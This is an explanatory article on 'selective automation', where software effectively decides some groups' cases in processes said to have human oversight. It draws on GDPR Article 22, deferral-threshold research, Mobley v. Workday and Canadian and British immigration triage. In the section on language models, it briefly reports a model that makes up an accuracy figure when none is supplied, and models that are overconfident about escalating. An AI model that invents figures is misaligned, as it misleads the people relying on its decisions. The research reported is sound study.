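# Selective automation: groups who get machine decisions in processes that people are said to oversee

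## What selective automation is

Selective automation occurs when a decision process combines software with human review, but the software in effect decides some groups of cases by itself while people take a real part in deciding the others. The organisation can truthfully say that its staff review automated recommendations, even though people whose cases fall in the automated groups get machine decisions. The term comes from scholarship on European data protection law, which treats decisions differently depending on whether a person took part in them. Selective automation can arise wherever an organisation handles many similar cases, as welfare offices, banks, employers and immigration authorities do.

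In a common process of this kind, someone applies for a benefit, and software compares the application with a set of rules or with patterns in past cases. It then produces a recommendation, a proposed outcome for that case, such as paying or refusing the claim. A reviewer, a staff member whose job is to examine the recommendation and who may change it, looks at the file. The office then sends the applicant a final decision.

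A decision is effectively automated if no person had a real chance to change what the software produced, whether or not someone signed it. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), describes an employee who routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any influence on the result, and treats those decisions as automated. Under the same guidance, real oversight requires someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. A reviewer who reads a file properly, could reverse the recommendation and decides to let it stand has taken part in the decision, however rarely they disagree with the software.

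Two rates help describe what reviewers do across many cases. The automation rate is the share of cases that the process settles without any reviewer. The override rate is the share of reviewed recommendations that reviewers change. An organisation can calculate both rates for all its cases together or for each group separately, but the overall rates can hide large differences between groups.

### An office with 10,000 claims

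Suppose an office handles 10,000 benefit claims in a year, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. A reviewer signs off on every claim, but reviewers change 10% of the recommendations about group A and none about group B.

| | Claims reviewed | Recommendations changed | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8,000 | 800 | 10% |
| Group B | 2,000 | 0 | 0% |
| All claims | 10,000 | 800 | 8% |

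Staff corrected the software's recommendations 800 times, but never for anyone in group B. An outsider who sees only the bottom row will probably conclude from the 800 corrections that people supervise this software. The lack of corrections in group B raises a suspicion but proves nothing, because the software might have been right about all 2,000 of those claims.

The overall override rate can hide group B's zero rate because it is an average of the group rates, weighted by group size: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 0% = 8%. The smaller group B is, the less it lowers the average and the harder its zero rate is to detect. If only 500 of the 10,000 claims came from group B, and reviewers still changed 10% of the rest, the overall rate would be 9.5%. With 100 claims it would be 9.9%, which hardly anyone would distinguish from 10%. By contrast, if reviewers changed nothing for anybody, the overall rate would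 be zero, and a manager or journalist could spot that from a single published number.

The automation rate in this example is zero for both groups, because a reviewer handled every claim. If the office then settles all of group B's claims without sending them to a reviewer, group B's automation rate becomes 100% and the rate for the whole office becomes 20%. The override rate rises from 8% to 10%, because unreviewed claims drop out of the calculation. The office's best-known measure of supervision has therefore improved, even though group B's claims no longer get even a reviewer's signature. Readers of such statistics need both rates for each group.

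A "group" here may be people who share a nationality, an age band or a postcode. It may also be a type of case, such as claims below a certain sum, or every case in which the software recommends approval. Only some of these groups overlap with the ones that discrimination law protects.

### How it happens, and to whom

Selective automation comes about in three main ways. An organisation may let software decide any case when the model's certainty is above a set level, so a person rarely reviews cases from groups that usually score above that level. It may use software to screen cases before any person sees them, or have people check only one of the possible outcomes, such as refusals. Or it may send every case to a reviewer, but the reviewers look less closely at cases from some groups and accept the software's recommendation.

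The automated outcome does not have to be bad for the person. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) describes two immigration systems that automate only approvals. Under the rules of the European Travel Information and Authorisation System, which covers visitors who do not need a visa, software checks each application against databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. If there is no match, the system issues the travel authorisation automatically. A match sends the application to national officials, who decide it by hand, so every refusal involves a person. In family immigration and citizenship cases at the Norwegian Directorate of Immigration, software likewise completes the approvals, and caseworkers assess whatever it does not approve.

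Human attention does not always benefit the people who receive it. Between 2015 and 2020, the British Home Office used a "visa streaming" tool that assigned applicants to one of three risk levels, partly on the basis of nationality, and officers scrutinised them more or less accordingly. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the law firm Foxglove challenged the tool as discriminatory, and their complaint concerned the applicants whom officers scrutinised most. The Home Office replied that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". It abandoned the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case, and Palmiotto notes that the full details of the algorithm remain unknown. Allocation and decision are separate, as the Home Office's defence assumes, only if officers are equally free, and equally likely, to depart from the outcome implied by each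 risk level.

### Article 22 and the article that named the problem

The law behind the idea is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main statute on personal data. It gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Because of the word "solely", Article 22 does not apply if a person takes a meaningful part in the decision. If nobody does, the automated decision must be necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Safeguards, such as a right to human intervention, are also required.

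European law has contained a similar right since the Data Protection Directive of 1995. Under both versions, an organisation can try to avoid the right by putting a person somewhere in the process and declaring that the decision is no longer solely automated. Regulators responded by asking for "meaningful" human involvement, which national courts and authorities judge case by case.

In *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning*, a short paper for researchers in human–computer interaction, Veale, Binns and Van Kleek (2018) saw two difficulties with that standard. The first arises when an organisation expects its software to outperform its staff. A reviewer who regularly disagreed with such software would be acting arbitrarily at best and doing harm at worst, so meaningful input becomes very hard to provide. They conclude that the law would always have to regard such a system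 as solely automated. The second is that a regulator, or even the organisation itself, would find it hard to tell whether the human input in a given system is meaningful.

Two of those researchers took up the structure of the process itself three years later. Reuben Binns and Michael Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, an article in the journal *International Data Privacy Law*, looked at decisions that pass through several stages, some manual and some automated. They worked with stylised examples grounded in real systems and identified five complications for Article 22:

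1. A process may have adequate human input in general and still automate the decisions about a subset of people.
2. In a chain of scores, rankings and approvals, it is unclear which step is the "decision" that the law refers to.
3. Article 22 covers only decisions with significant effects, and these could be the effects that a process might have or only those that it turned out to have.
4. An automated step early in the process can close off outcomes before a person further along has any chance to choose them.
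5. Concentrating on the final step may distract from earlier steps and from how much they matter.

In practice, the complications occur together. When recruitment software discards half of the applications and a manager reads the rest, the discarded applicants are the subset who get no human input. They also lose their chance at an early step, and lawyers can argue about whether discarding their applications was a decision or only preparation for one.

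Selective automation, the first item on the list, depends on Binns and Veale's distinction between single-step automated decisions and multi-stage profiling systems. In a single-step system, data goes in, a decision comes out, and a person either takes part or does not. In a multi-stage system, human involvement can vary from case to case, so no single answer covers the whole system. *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR* (Davis and Schwemer, 2023) quotes Binns and Veale's description of human intervention as potentially "stratified by stages or by particular decision outcomes". Staff may take part at one stage but not another, or they may see the cases heading for refusal but never those heading for approval.

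The legal problem arises because Article 22 gives an individual a right concerning "a decision" about them, while organisations arrange human input for a whole process by hiring reviewers, training them and writing procedures for them. Much of the evidence that authorities examine also concerns the whole process. Palmiotto lists reporting lines, chains of approval, staff training and internal policies among the things that national courts and regulators consider. The benefits office in the example could show evidence of all of these, together with 800 corrected recommendations. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed Binns and Veale's article for Jotwell in 2022, observed that an organisation can add human input for the people it deals with as a group, which affects whether Article 22 applies, but some of them may still get no protection from it.

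Suppose that the reviewers in the example had no real chance to change the recommendations about group B. If a court judged the office's process as a whole, it would find plenty of human involvement, and none of the 10,000 claimants could rely on Article 22. If it judged each decision separately, 2,000 claimants could rely on it and 8,000 could not, although all of them filled in the same form and received the same kind of letter. Judging each decision separately fits the wording of Article 22 better, but it is much harder to use, because a claimant sees one letter and cannot tell from it whether the reviewer did anything. Veale and colleagues point to an exception for some French administrative decisions, where a rule lets people learn how, and how much, an algorithm contributed to the decision about them.

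Binns and Veale read Article 22 of the GDPR as covering automated decisions with significant effects "regardless of their valence", meaning good effects as well as bad. The Law Enforcement Directive, a parallel EU law for police and similar authorities, restricts automated decisions with "adverse" legal effects, and they take the absence of that word from Article 22 as a sign that the GDPR is broader. Palmiotto accepts the argument and applies it to immigration, so that an automatic grant of residence needs a legal basis and safeguards just as an automatic refusal would. On this reading, the Norwegian approvals are solely automated decisions, even though a caseworker is involved in every refusal.

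Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could turn all this into clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic settings. Davis and Schwemer are more hopeful, and propose reading "decision" broadly enough to include a recommendation that leads to a particular result for someone. They cite the GDPR's preamble, which says that a decision may include a "measure", and argue that an inconsequential human step would otherwise defeat the law's purpose. In the benefits office, their reading could make each of the 10,000 recommendations a decision in its own right, so a claimant's rights would no longer depend on how much attention a reviewer gave the file.

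They also raise the obvious objection that if a recommendation already counts as a solely automated decision, it is hard to see what the word "solely" adds, and courts try to give every word of a statute some meaning. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since partly accepted that a recommendation can count, in a case about credit scores that played a "determining role" in whether banks would lend. That test is easier to apply to a bank that nearly always follows the score than to an office whose reviewers depart from the software for one group of claimants but never for another.

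## How confidence thresholds automate some groups more than others

An organisation can automate far more of one group's cases than another's without a rule about groups, by letting a model's certainty determine which cases its staff review. Passing a case to a person is called deferral, and the level of certainty the model must reach for a case to skip review is called the confidence threshold. Some offices instead sort cases by fixed rules, such as the size of a claim.

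### One threshold, two groups

For each case, the model produces a number p between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the right answer is yes, for instance that a claim is valid. A p of 0.97 is a confident yes, and a p of 0.03 is an equally confident no. The model's confidence in its preferred answer is therefore max(p, 1 − p), the larger of the two numbers, which never falls below 0.5. The office chooses a threshold t and applies it in two steps:

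1. If max(p, 1 − p) ≥ t, software settles the case according to the model's answer.
2. Otherwise, the case goes to a reviewer.

With t = 0.9, software approves every case with a p of 0.9 or more and refuses every case with a p of 0.1 or less. Reviewers get everything in between. A group's automation rate is then

P(max(p, 1 − p) ≥ t | group),

the probability that a case from that group scores close enough to 0 or 1. The average score says almost nothing about this rate. Suppose that half of one group's cases score 0.05 and the other half 0.95, while every case in another group scores 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, but software settles all of the first group's cases and none of the second's. Real groups differ less starkly, and often for dull reasons: one group's files may be more complete, or its members' circumstances more alike.

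Suppose an office applies a threshold of t = 0.9 to 9,000 cases from group A and 1,000 from group B. Many of group A's scores lie in the middle of the range, so only 40% of its cases reach the threshold. Group B's scores cluster near 0 and 1, so 85% of its cases reach it.

| | Cases | Automated | Reviewed | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9,000 | 3,600 | 5,400 | 40% |
| Group B | 1,000 | 850 | 150 | 85% |
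| All cases | 10,000 | 4,450 | 5,550 | 44.5% |

Staff review 55.5% of all cases, so the office can truthfully say that they handle most of them, but they review only 15% of group B's. If 8% of group B's automated decisions are wrong, no one reviews those 68 errors, and the override rate doesn't include them. Reviewers are also unlikely to notice a pattern, because group B makes up 10% of the office's cases but only 2.7% of those they review.

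The model could make those 68 errors even if its probabilities were accurate, since an average confidence of 92% in those cases implies an error rate of 8%. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) show how such a threshold follows from the costs of reviews and wrong decisions. Automating a case with confidence q costs, on average, (1 − q) times the cost of a wrong decision. If the probabilities are accurate, the cheapest threshold is the point where this equals the cost of a review, which is q = 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of a wrong decision). A threshold of 0.9 therefore suits an office for which a wrong decision costs ten times as much as a review. The office estimates this ratio itself, and a claimant who loses several months' benefit would probably put it higher.

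### How a model can be confident and wrong

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right. A model can be calibrated for the whole population but not for a group within it. Suppose that nine in ten of the cases with 95% confidence come from group A, where the model is right 96% of the time, and the rest come from group B, where it is right 86% of the time. The overall accuracy is 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 86% = 95%, which matches the model's stated confidence.

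This kind of overconfidence changes which cases the machine decides. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that if a model overstates its chance of being right by a constant amount, the effective threshold drops by the same amount. Suppose an office sets a threshold of 0.9 for everyone in its manual, but the model overstates its chance of being right by nine percentage points for group B alone. The effective threshold for group B is then 0.81.

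Scarce training data can raise or lower a group's automation rate. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025), a legal and technical analysis of uncertainty thresholds, emphasises the case in which it lowers the rate. Loan applicants from under-represented groups often have thin or noisy credit histories, so the model is less certain about them and they go to manual review more often. The well-documented majority then gets most of the automated decisions. But a model trained on few examples from a group may also apply a pattern that holds for everyone else to that group with full confidence, which raises the group's automation rate.

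That pattern often arises because the model relies on a proxy, a feature that usually accompanies the right answer without being the reason for it. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) give the example of a model that detects fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, whose illness may still be undiagnosed and untreated. A postcode or a type of employment contract could mislead a benefits model in the same way.

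### Research on when a model should hand over

Jones and colleagues studied selective classification, in which a model answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold. They divided each of five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text into groups, and measured how accurate the remaining answers were as they raised the threshold. Average accuracy improved on all five datasets, but the results were much less encouraging for the worst group, the one with the lowest accuracy when the model answers everything.

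In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the researchers raised the threshold until the model answered only half of the cases. Accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group. The error rate fell by less than a third in the worst group and by more than three-quarters in the next-worst. In a task about hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst group fell as the threshold rose, because the model was more likely to be wrong about these people when it was more confident. The other three datasets gave mixed results.

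To explain this, Jones and colleagues give each answer a margin, which is the model's confidence if the answer is right and minus that confidence if it is wrong. A threshold removes the answers with margins near zero. If a group's margins form a symmetrical bell curve centred below zero, confident errors outnumber confident correct answers, so raising the threshold increases the share of errors among the answers that remain. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of symmetrical distributions, raising the threshold improves accuracy if the model was right at least half of the time to begin with and reduces it otherwise. An office that responds to complaints by raising its threshold may therefore automate fewer decisions about the worst-served group but get a larger share of them wrong. The researchers also plot each group's "coverage", which is the same as its automation rate,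 but they leave the fairness of unequal coverage to future work.

Confidence routing can also work very well. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) studied how to divide retinal photographs between doctors and a model that detects diabetic eye disease. Doctors alone made errors in about 5.5% of cases and the model alone in about 4%. Dividing the images between them reduced the rate to about 3.5%, partly because doctors who no longer had to grade easy images could give second opinions on hard ones. The simplest score the researchers used to sort images was p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and ranks cases in exactly the reverse order of max(p, 1 − p). With this score they could set aside 35% of the images, and the model made no errors on that set. Using separate models trained to predict errors by the doctors and by the diagnostic model raised that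 share to 44%.

Sending those images to a doctor would have wasted the doctor's time. However, Raghu and colleagues minimise the total error over all images, without accounting for who the patients are. A division of labour could minimise that total even if most of the remaining errors fell on one group.

A fixed threshold also doesn't account for how accurate the reviewers are. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed a method that does, called learning to defer. Earlier methods gave the model a constant penalty in training for each case it passed to a reviewer. Learning to defer replaces that constant with the reviewer's error on the case, so the model learns to keep a doubtful case if the reviewer would probably do worse.

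The researchers tested the method on records of American criminal defendants and of hospital patients. In place of human reviewers, they used a second model that had information the first model lacked. Its error rate was 24% for the defendants and 16% for the patients, compared with 29% and 21% for the first model. In one experiment, they made the simulated reviewer less reliable for some groups by reversing each of its predictions about younger defendants, or about male patients, with a probability of 30%. The first model then sent the reviewer fewer cases from those groups and more from the others, and the best combinations of model and reviewer were more accurate than either alone.

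The system succeeded by giving more machine decisions to the people its reviewer served badly. That is sensible if nobody can improve the reviewer, but in a real office somebody usually can. A model trained on the reviewers' past mistakes would make those mistakes less visible and so less likely to prompt retraining.

More recent work has not settled how to make deferral fair. *Predict Responsibly* included a penalty for unequal error rates between groups, but the newer method in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) has no explicit fairness constraint. That paper also warns that patterns of deferral in a lending system could reveal applicants' demographic characteristics. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) says that abstention has a mixed record as a fairness measure.

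*Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reports how often models that predict pupils' answers to mathematics questions withheld their predictions for each group. The models withheld about 20% of predictions overall, and between 19% and 22% for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender. The gap was wider by school year, with 15–18% withheld for younger pupils and 22–29% for older ones. The paper attributes this to the harder questions that older pupils face, and does not treat it as unfair. The explanation is plausible, and it shows why a difference in automation rates proves little until someone checks how difficult each group's cases are.

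Thresholds may also affect how well people judge the cases they do see. Most deferral methods assume that reviewers perform equally well whatever mix of cases they receive. In a user study for *Too Much of the Same* (2026), participants were less accurate on whichever type of case they saw most often. After a long run of identical answers, they were also more likely to switch to a wrong one. The evidence for this last pattern is exploratory, but it is a reason for an office to recheck reviewers' accuracy whenever it moves the threshold.

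### Language models as first-stage deciders

Organisations now also use large language models to make a first decision and to choose which cases to escalate to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight such models, since overtaken by newer ones, on records of human decisions that included 20,000 loan applications. Each model predicted the human decision, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. The researchers used these choices to work out the accuracy at which each model escalated half of the time. This implicit threshold ranged from about 54% for two models to more than 90% for four others, and could not be predicted from a model's size or developer. An office that only tells a language model to escalate when unsure is therefore using a threshold that nobody chose.

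The researchers also divided the cases by features such as the applicant's credit score and compared each model's implied estimate of its accuracy with its real accuracy. The model was overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and a real accuracy of 78%. But its estimate was 38 points too low on one type of loan application and 27 points too high on one type of online comment. Discrimination law does not protect these groups, but the errors cancel out in the average just as they do between groups A and B.

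Training can correct the escalation rule. After the researchers fine-tuned one model on worked examples that weighed the harm of an error against the burden of escalating, it chose the better option by that comparison in almost every test. However, the prompts included the accuracy of predictions for the relevant type of case. Without that figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. For the method to work for every group, an office must first measure prediction accuracy in each one.

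Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, asked a small language model to state its confidence in 10,705 answers. The stated scores took only eight distinct values and barely separated right answers from wrong ones. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity did much better, but nearly all of the test questions were about passages of text, so the result may not carry over to decisions about people.

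### What the fixes cost

The simplest fix is a stricter threshold for everybody, but this quickly increases reviewers' work. With their best score, Alves and Vermeersch could automate 85.5% of answers if 90% of the automated answers had to be right, 62.1% if the target was 95%, and 38.2% if it was 97%. Going from the loosest target to the strictest therefore raises the share that people must review from 14.5% to 61.8%, more than four times as much work. The extra review affects all groups, including those for which the model was already reliable.

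An office can instead set a separate threshold for each group, for example to give all groups the same automation rate. In the example above, raising group B's threshold until its rate falls to 40% sends another 450 cases to reviewers and increases their work by 8%. If the machine is wrong on those cases at least as often as on the rest of group B's automated cases, reviewers now receive at least 36 of the 68 errors.

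Suppose the office cannot do the extra reviews and automates 44.5% of each group. Then 405 cases from group B move to reviewers, and the model decides 405 more from group A. The model was less than 90% sure of those group A cases, so if its probabilities are accurate, it gets more than 40 of them wrong. Group B has fewer unreviewed errors, but the total across both groups may rise. Equal rates also ignore differences in difficulty. In the case of the mathematics pupils, a person would review easy questions while the model handled harder ones.

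Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, tested separate thresholds on a related problem. Their models return a set of possible labels for an image, and the threshold controls how often the set contains the right one. In one test with bird photographs, a shared threshold aimed at 90% achieved 89% overall but only 51% for waterbirds on land. Separate thresholds closed most of such gaps without retraining. The researchers also show that small groups do badly under a shared threshold because the smaller a group's share of the data used to set it, the less the group affects where it falls. The worst group falls short of the target by (1 − π) times the gap between the other groups' success rate and its own, where π is its share of that data.

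Calibration by group corrects the model's probabilities without changing the threshold. If the model has been right about group B only 86% of the time when it reported 95% confidence, the office replaces 95% with 86%, which is below the threshold, so the case goes to a reviewer. Automation rates may still differ between groups, but the same confidence now means the same risk of error in each. Calibration requires cases with known outcomes, and small groups have few of them. With 100 checked cases and an accuracy near 90%, the margin of error is about six points either way, too wide to tell 86% from 91%. Some outcomes never become known. A lender, for example, does not learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which calibrates language models that grade other models' answers, warns that groups missing from the calibration data may get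 no protection.

Raising a threshold and recalibrating scores both send a group's least certain cases to reviewers first, if they keep the cases in the same order of confidence. This is a weakness in a group like the one in the celebrity photographs, where the worst errors are among the most certain cases. Those cases stay automated until almost all the others have gone to a person. An office can get them reviewed by sending reviewers a random sample of automated cases, or by using something other than confidence to choose cases.

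Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, take the second course. Their system looks for subgroups that get bad predictions much more often than others with similar qualifications, then compares each suspect case with its nearest neighbours in the data. If a confident prediction looks unfair, the case can go to a person with the reasons for suspicion. If an uncertain prediction looks unfair, the system reverses it. This reversal rule saves reviewers' time, but it gives a machine decision to someone whose case an ordinary confidence threshold would have sent to a person.

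Fairness constraints also usually reduce accuracy somewhat. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) used group-specific thresholds for the decisions themselves, without deferral. On two standard datasets, they approximately met three fairness criteria at once and lost little more accuracy than an ideal method would.

### Using group membership to set a threshold

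Fixes that act on groups directly require the organisation to know who belongs to which group and to treat people differently because of it, which British equality law makes difficult. A single threshold is neutral on its face, so Sargeant and colleagues think a claim against it is more likely to be for indirect discrimination. The organisation can defend itself by showing that the threshold is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim, and a court would ask whether the organisation had considered less discriminatory alternatives. Sargeant and colleagues list group-specific thresholds among those alternatives.

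But a rule that sets the threshold at 0.9 for one ethnic group and 0.96 for another explicitly uses a protected characteristic. That invites a claim of direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of such a characteristic. The law allows almost no one to justify this, whatever their motives. The claim might depend on whether human review counts as less favourable treatment. If the model recommends approval with a confidence score of 0.93, a person in the first group would be approved immediately, while a person in the second would wait for a caseworker. If the model recommends refusal, the person who waits may be better off.

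Data protection law adds a second obstacle. The GDPR sets stricter conditions for using special categories of data, which include ethnicity, religion and health but not sex or age. Since the reforms of 2025, British law has allowed most solely automated decisions, provided there are safeguards, but it keeps tighter restrictions on those based even partly on special-category data. If an office uses ethnicity to choose the threshold, its automated decisions arguably fall under those restrictions.

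Some methods need group labels to train the model but not when it decides a case. Jones and colleagues found that thresholds helped every group if the model had first been trained to do well on its worst-performing group. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) proposes a deferral system for medical images that does not need a patient's demographic group at diagnosis. Octadion and colleagues predicted the group from the image, and separate thresholds for each group still closed most of the gap. For decisions about people, prediction may not avoid the need for sensitive data, since a guess about someone's ethnicity is still data about their ethnicity.

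## Early filters and processes where only one outcome is reviewed

Early filters and one-sided review sort cases by the model's answer, whereas a confidence threshold sends doubtful cases to people whatever the answer. An early filter removes cases before anyone looks at them. In one-sided review, as in the Norwegian immigration system, software can decide a case only one way, usually in the person's favour.

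### An early filter with 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs at a company. Software rejects 700 of them, including 180 of the 200 older applicants, and recruiters carefully read the other 300 applications. The company can truthfully say that a person made every hire, but nobody read the 700 applications that the software rejected.

| | Applicants | Rejected by software | Read by recruiters | Automation rate |
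|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older applicants | 200 | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| Other applicants | 800 | 520 | 280 | 65% |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 70% |

If the recruiters then hire a tenth of each group they read, they take on 2 older applicants and 28 others. An audit of the recruiters alone would find equal treatment. But only 1% of all the older people who applied get a job, compared with 3.5% of the rest. To close that gap, the recruiters would have to hire 7 of the 20 older people they see, and they have no reason to think they should. Older people make up under 7% of the applications they read, but that could simply mean that few applied.

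A ranking can have the same effect as a filter without formally rejecting anybody. If software sorts 1,000 applications and the recruiters read from the top until they have filled the posts, they may stop at number 300. The other 700 applicants remain "under consideration" until the company closes the vacancy. The software in effect rejects everyone below the point where the recruiters stop reading, and the company may not record where that was.

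### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched lawsuit over this kind of screening is against Workday, an American company whose software many large employers use to receive and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes his allegation that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and been rejected every time. He also alleged that one of the jobs, at Hewlett Packard, had requirements that mirrored those of his existing contract work there, and that he applied for another, at Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

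Mobley alleged that the tools learned from biased data and that some employers' personality tests disadvantaged people with depression or anxiety. He argued that software could detect his race and age without his stating them, because his CV listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college.

The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. That July, Judge Rita Lin let him proceed with claims of disparate impact, the American term for a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had alleged nothing to suggest that Workday intended that harm.

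Workday had argued that the statutes covered employers, not software vendors. Lin held that they also cover an employer's agent, and that Workday could be one if employers had delegated the rejection of candidates to its tools. She contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to remove everyone over forty, where the spreadsheet's maker takes no part in choosing whom to hire. The late-night rejections helped Mobley at this stage because they made it plausible that software had decided. But a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss must take the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, so the ruling did not establish that software had rejected him.

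A fast rejection also doesn't show whose rule the software applied. An employer can set its system to reject anyone who lacks a particular licence, and the system will do so at any hour, including 1:50 a.m. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) excluded applicants whom software had screened using only the employer's criteria. That makes sense as a limit on Workday's liability, but for the applicant, a rejection under the employer's own rule is just as much an effectively automated decision.

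The 2025 order let Mobley notify other people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020, so that they could join the age claim as a "collective". Workday said that its AI could not reject anyone without some participation by the employer. Lin replied that the claim did not depend on automatic rejection, because a tool can take part in a decision without making it alone. Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". An applicant with a "low" score could belong to the collective even if a recruiter had read the whole application, so the collective may include many people who got human attention as well as others who got none.

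In July 2025, Lin widened the group to include applicants scored or screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In March 2026, she held that the federal age discrimination statute lets job applicants, as well as employees, bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive (2026) notes that two federal appeals courts have held the opposite. By late April, both sides had filed arguments on whether an appeals court should take up that question immediately, according to Mealey's *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (2026).

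Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) describes another ruling, issued on 22 June 2026. Lin let claims under California law proceed even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday had allegedly acted from its Californian headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software penalises signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

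On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the judge to certify a class action. They cited a Workday witness who said more than 356 million applications went through its recruiting software in 2024, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). On 10 November Workday opposed the request and moved to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday argues that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the great majority of those 15,000 people, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of its two filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet ruled on whether the tools discriminated.

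Workday argues from the plaintiffs' statements, which describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If the features were rejecting people en masse, one might expect a difference. But people who join a lawsuit about rejections have mostly been rejected, whichever employers they applied to, so their accounts are weak evidence of what the features changed. A proper test would compare outcomes for older and younger applicants at both sets of employers. Workday says that the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, and that their expert therefore did not analyse age.

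### Canada's triage of visitor visas

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), automates part of the favourable outcome. For a visitor visa, it has to decide whether the applicant is eligible and whether they are admissible, meaning that nothing such as a criminal record bars them from the country. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* describes how it divides this work for applications from abroad:

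1. Software sorts the applications, using rules that officers developed and patterns from data analysis.
2. If an application is routine, the software finds the applicant eligible. An officer then assesses admissibility and makes the final decision.
3. An officer decides both questions for every other application.

The officer in the second step can overturn the finding of eligibility. The software "never refuses or recommends refusing applications", according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee.

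IRCC has made only some of the inputs public. In an earlier briefing to the same committee, in February 2022, IRCC said that routine cases include some applicants whom Canada had approved for a visit in the previous ten years. The software sorts non-routine applications by complexity before assigning them to officers. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, on the immigration law blog Meurrens on Immigration, software approved the lowest-risk tier in the 2017 pilot on applications from China, and officers reviewed the medium- and high-risk tiers.

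An officer always makes the final decision on both routes, but for routine applicants, no human may consider eligibility unless the officer chooses to reopen the question. The rate at which officers overturn these findings would help show how often they reopen the question, but IRCC's list of tools doesn't include it. Some other Canadian programmes go further, such as electronic travel authorisations, where software approves some applications with no officer involved.

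The department has used the system longest for China and India, which it chose in 2018 because of their high application volumes. It does not appear to have published the share of applicants of each nationality who get an automatic finding. The ten-year criterion could produce large differences between nationalities even if the software ignores nationality. If officers used to refuse most applicants from a country, fewer people there have an earlier approval to count in their favour, so fewer files from that country qualify as routine. IRCC says that it reviews the system extensively for discriminatory effects, and its official assessment rates the system's impact as moderate.

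IRCC's current list describes the same division of labour as the 2022 briefings, but the method now covers more programmes. According to openparliament.ca, the government told Parliament in 2023 that it used data analysis to identify routine cases in three programmes: visitor visas, visitor records, and applications from spouses already in Canada. The list now also includes applications from spouses abroad. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reported in 2026 that applicants whom officers refuse or delay often cannot tell whether software sorted their file.

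### The British marriage triage tool

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses one-sided review to look for sham marriages, which couples enter to get around immigration rules. Registrars send it details of proposed marriages, and a triage tool rates each couple green or red. The Home Office does not investigate couples rated green. If the rating is red, an official reviews the case and decides whether to investigate. A red rating can put someone's immigration status at risk and may lead to deportation, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021).

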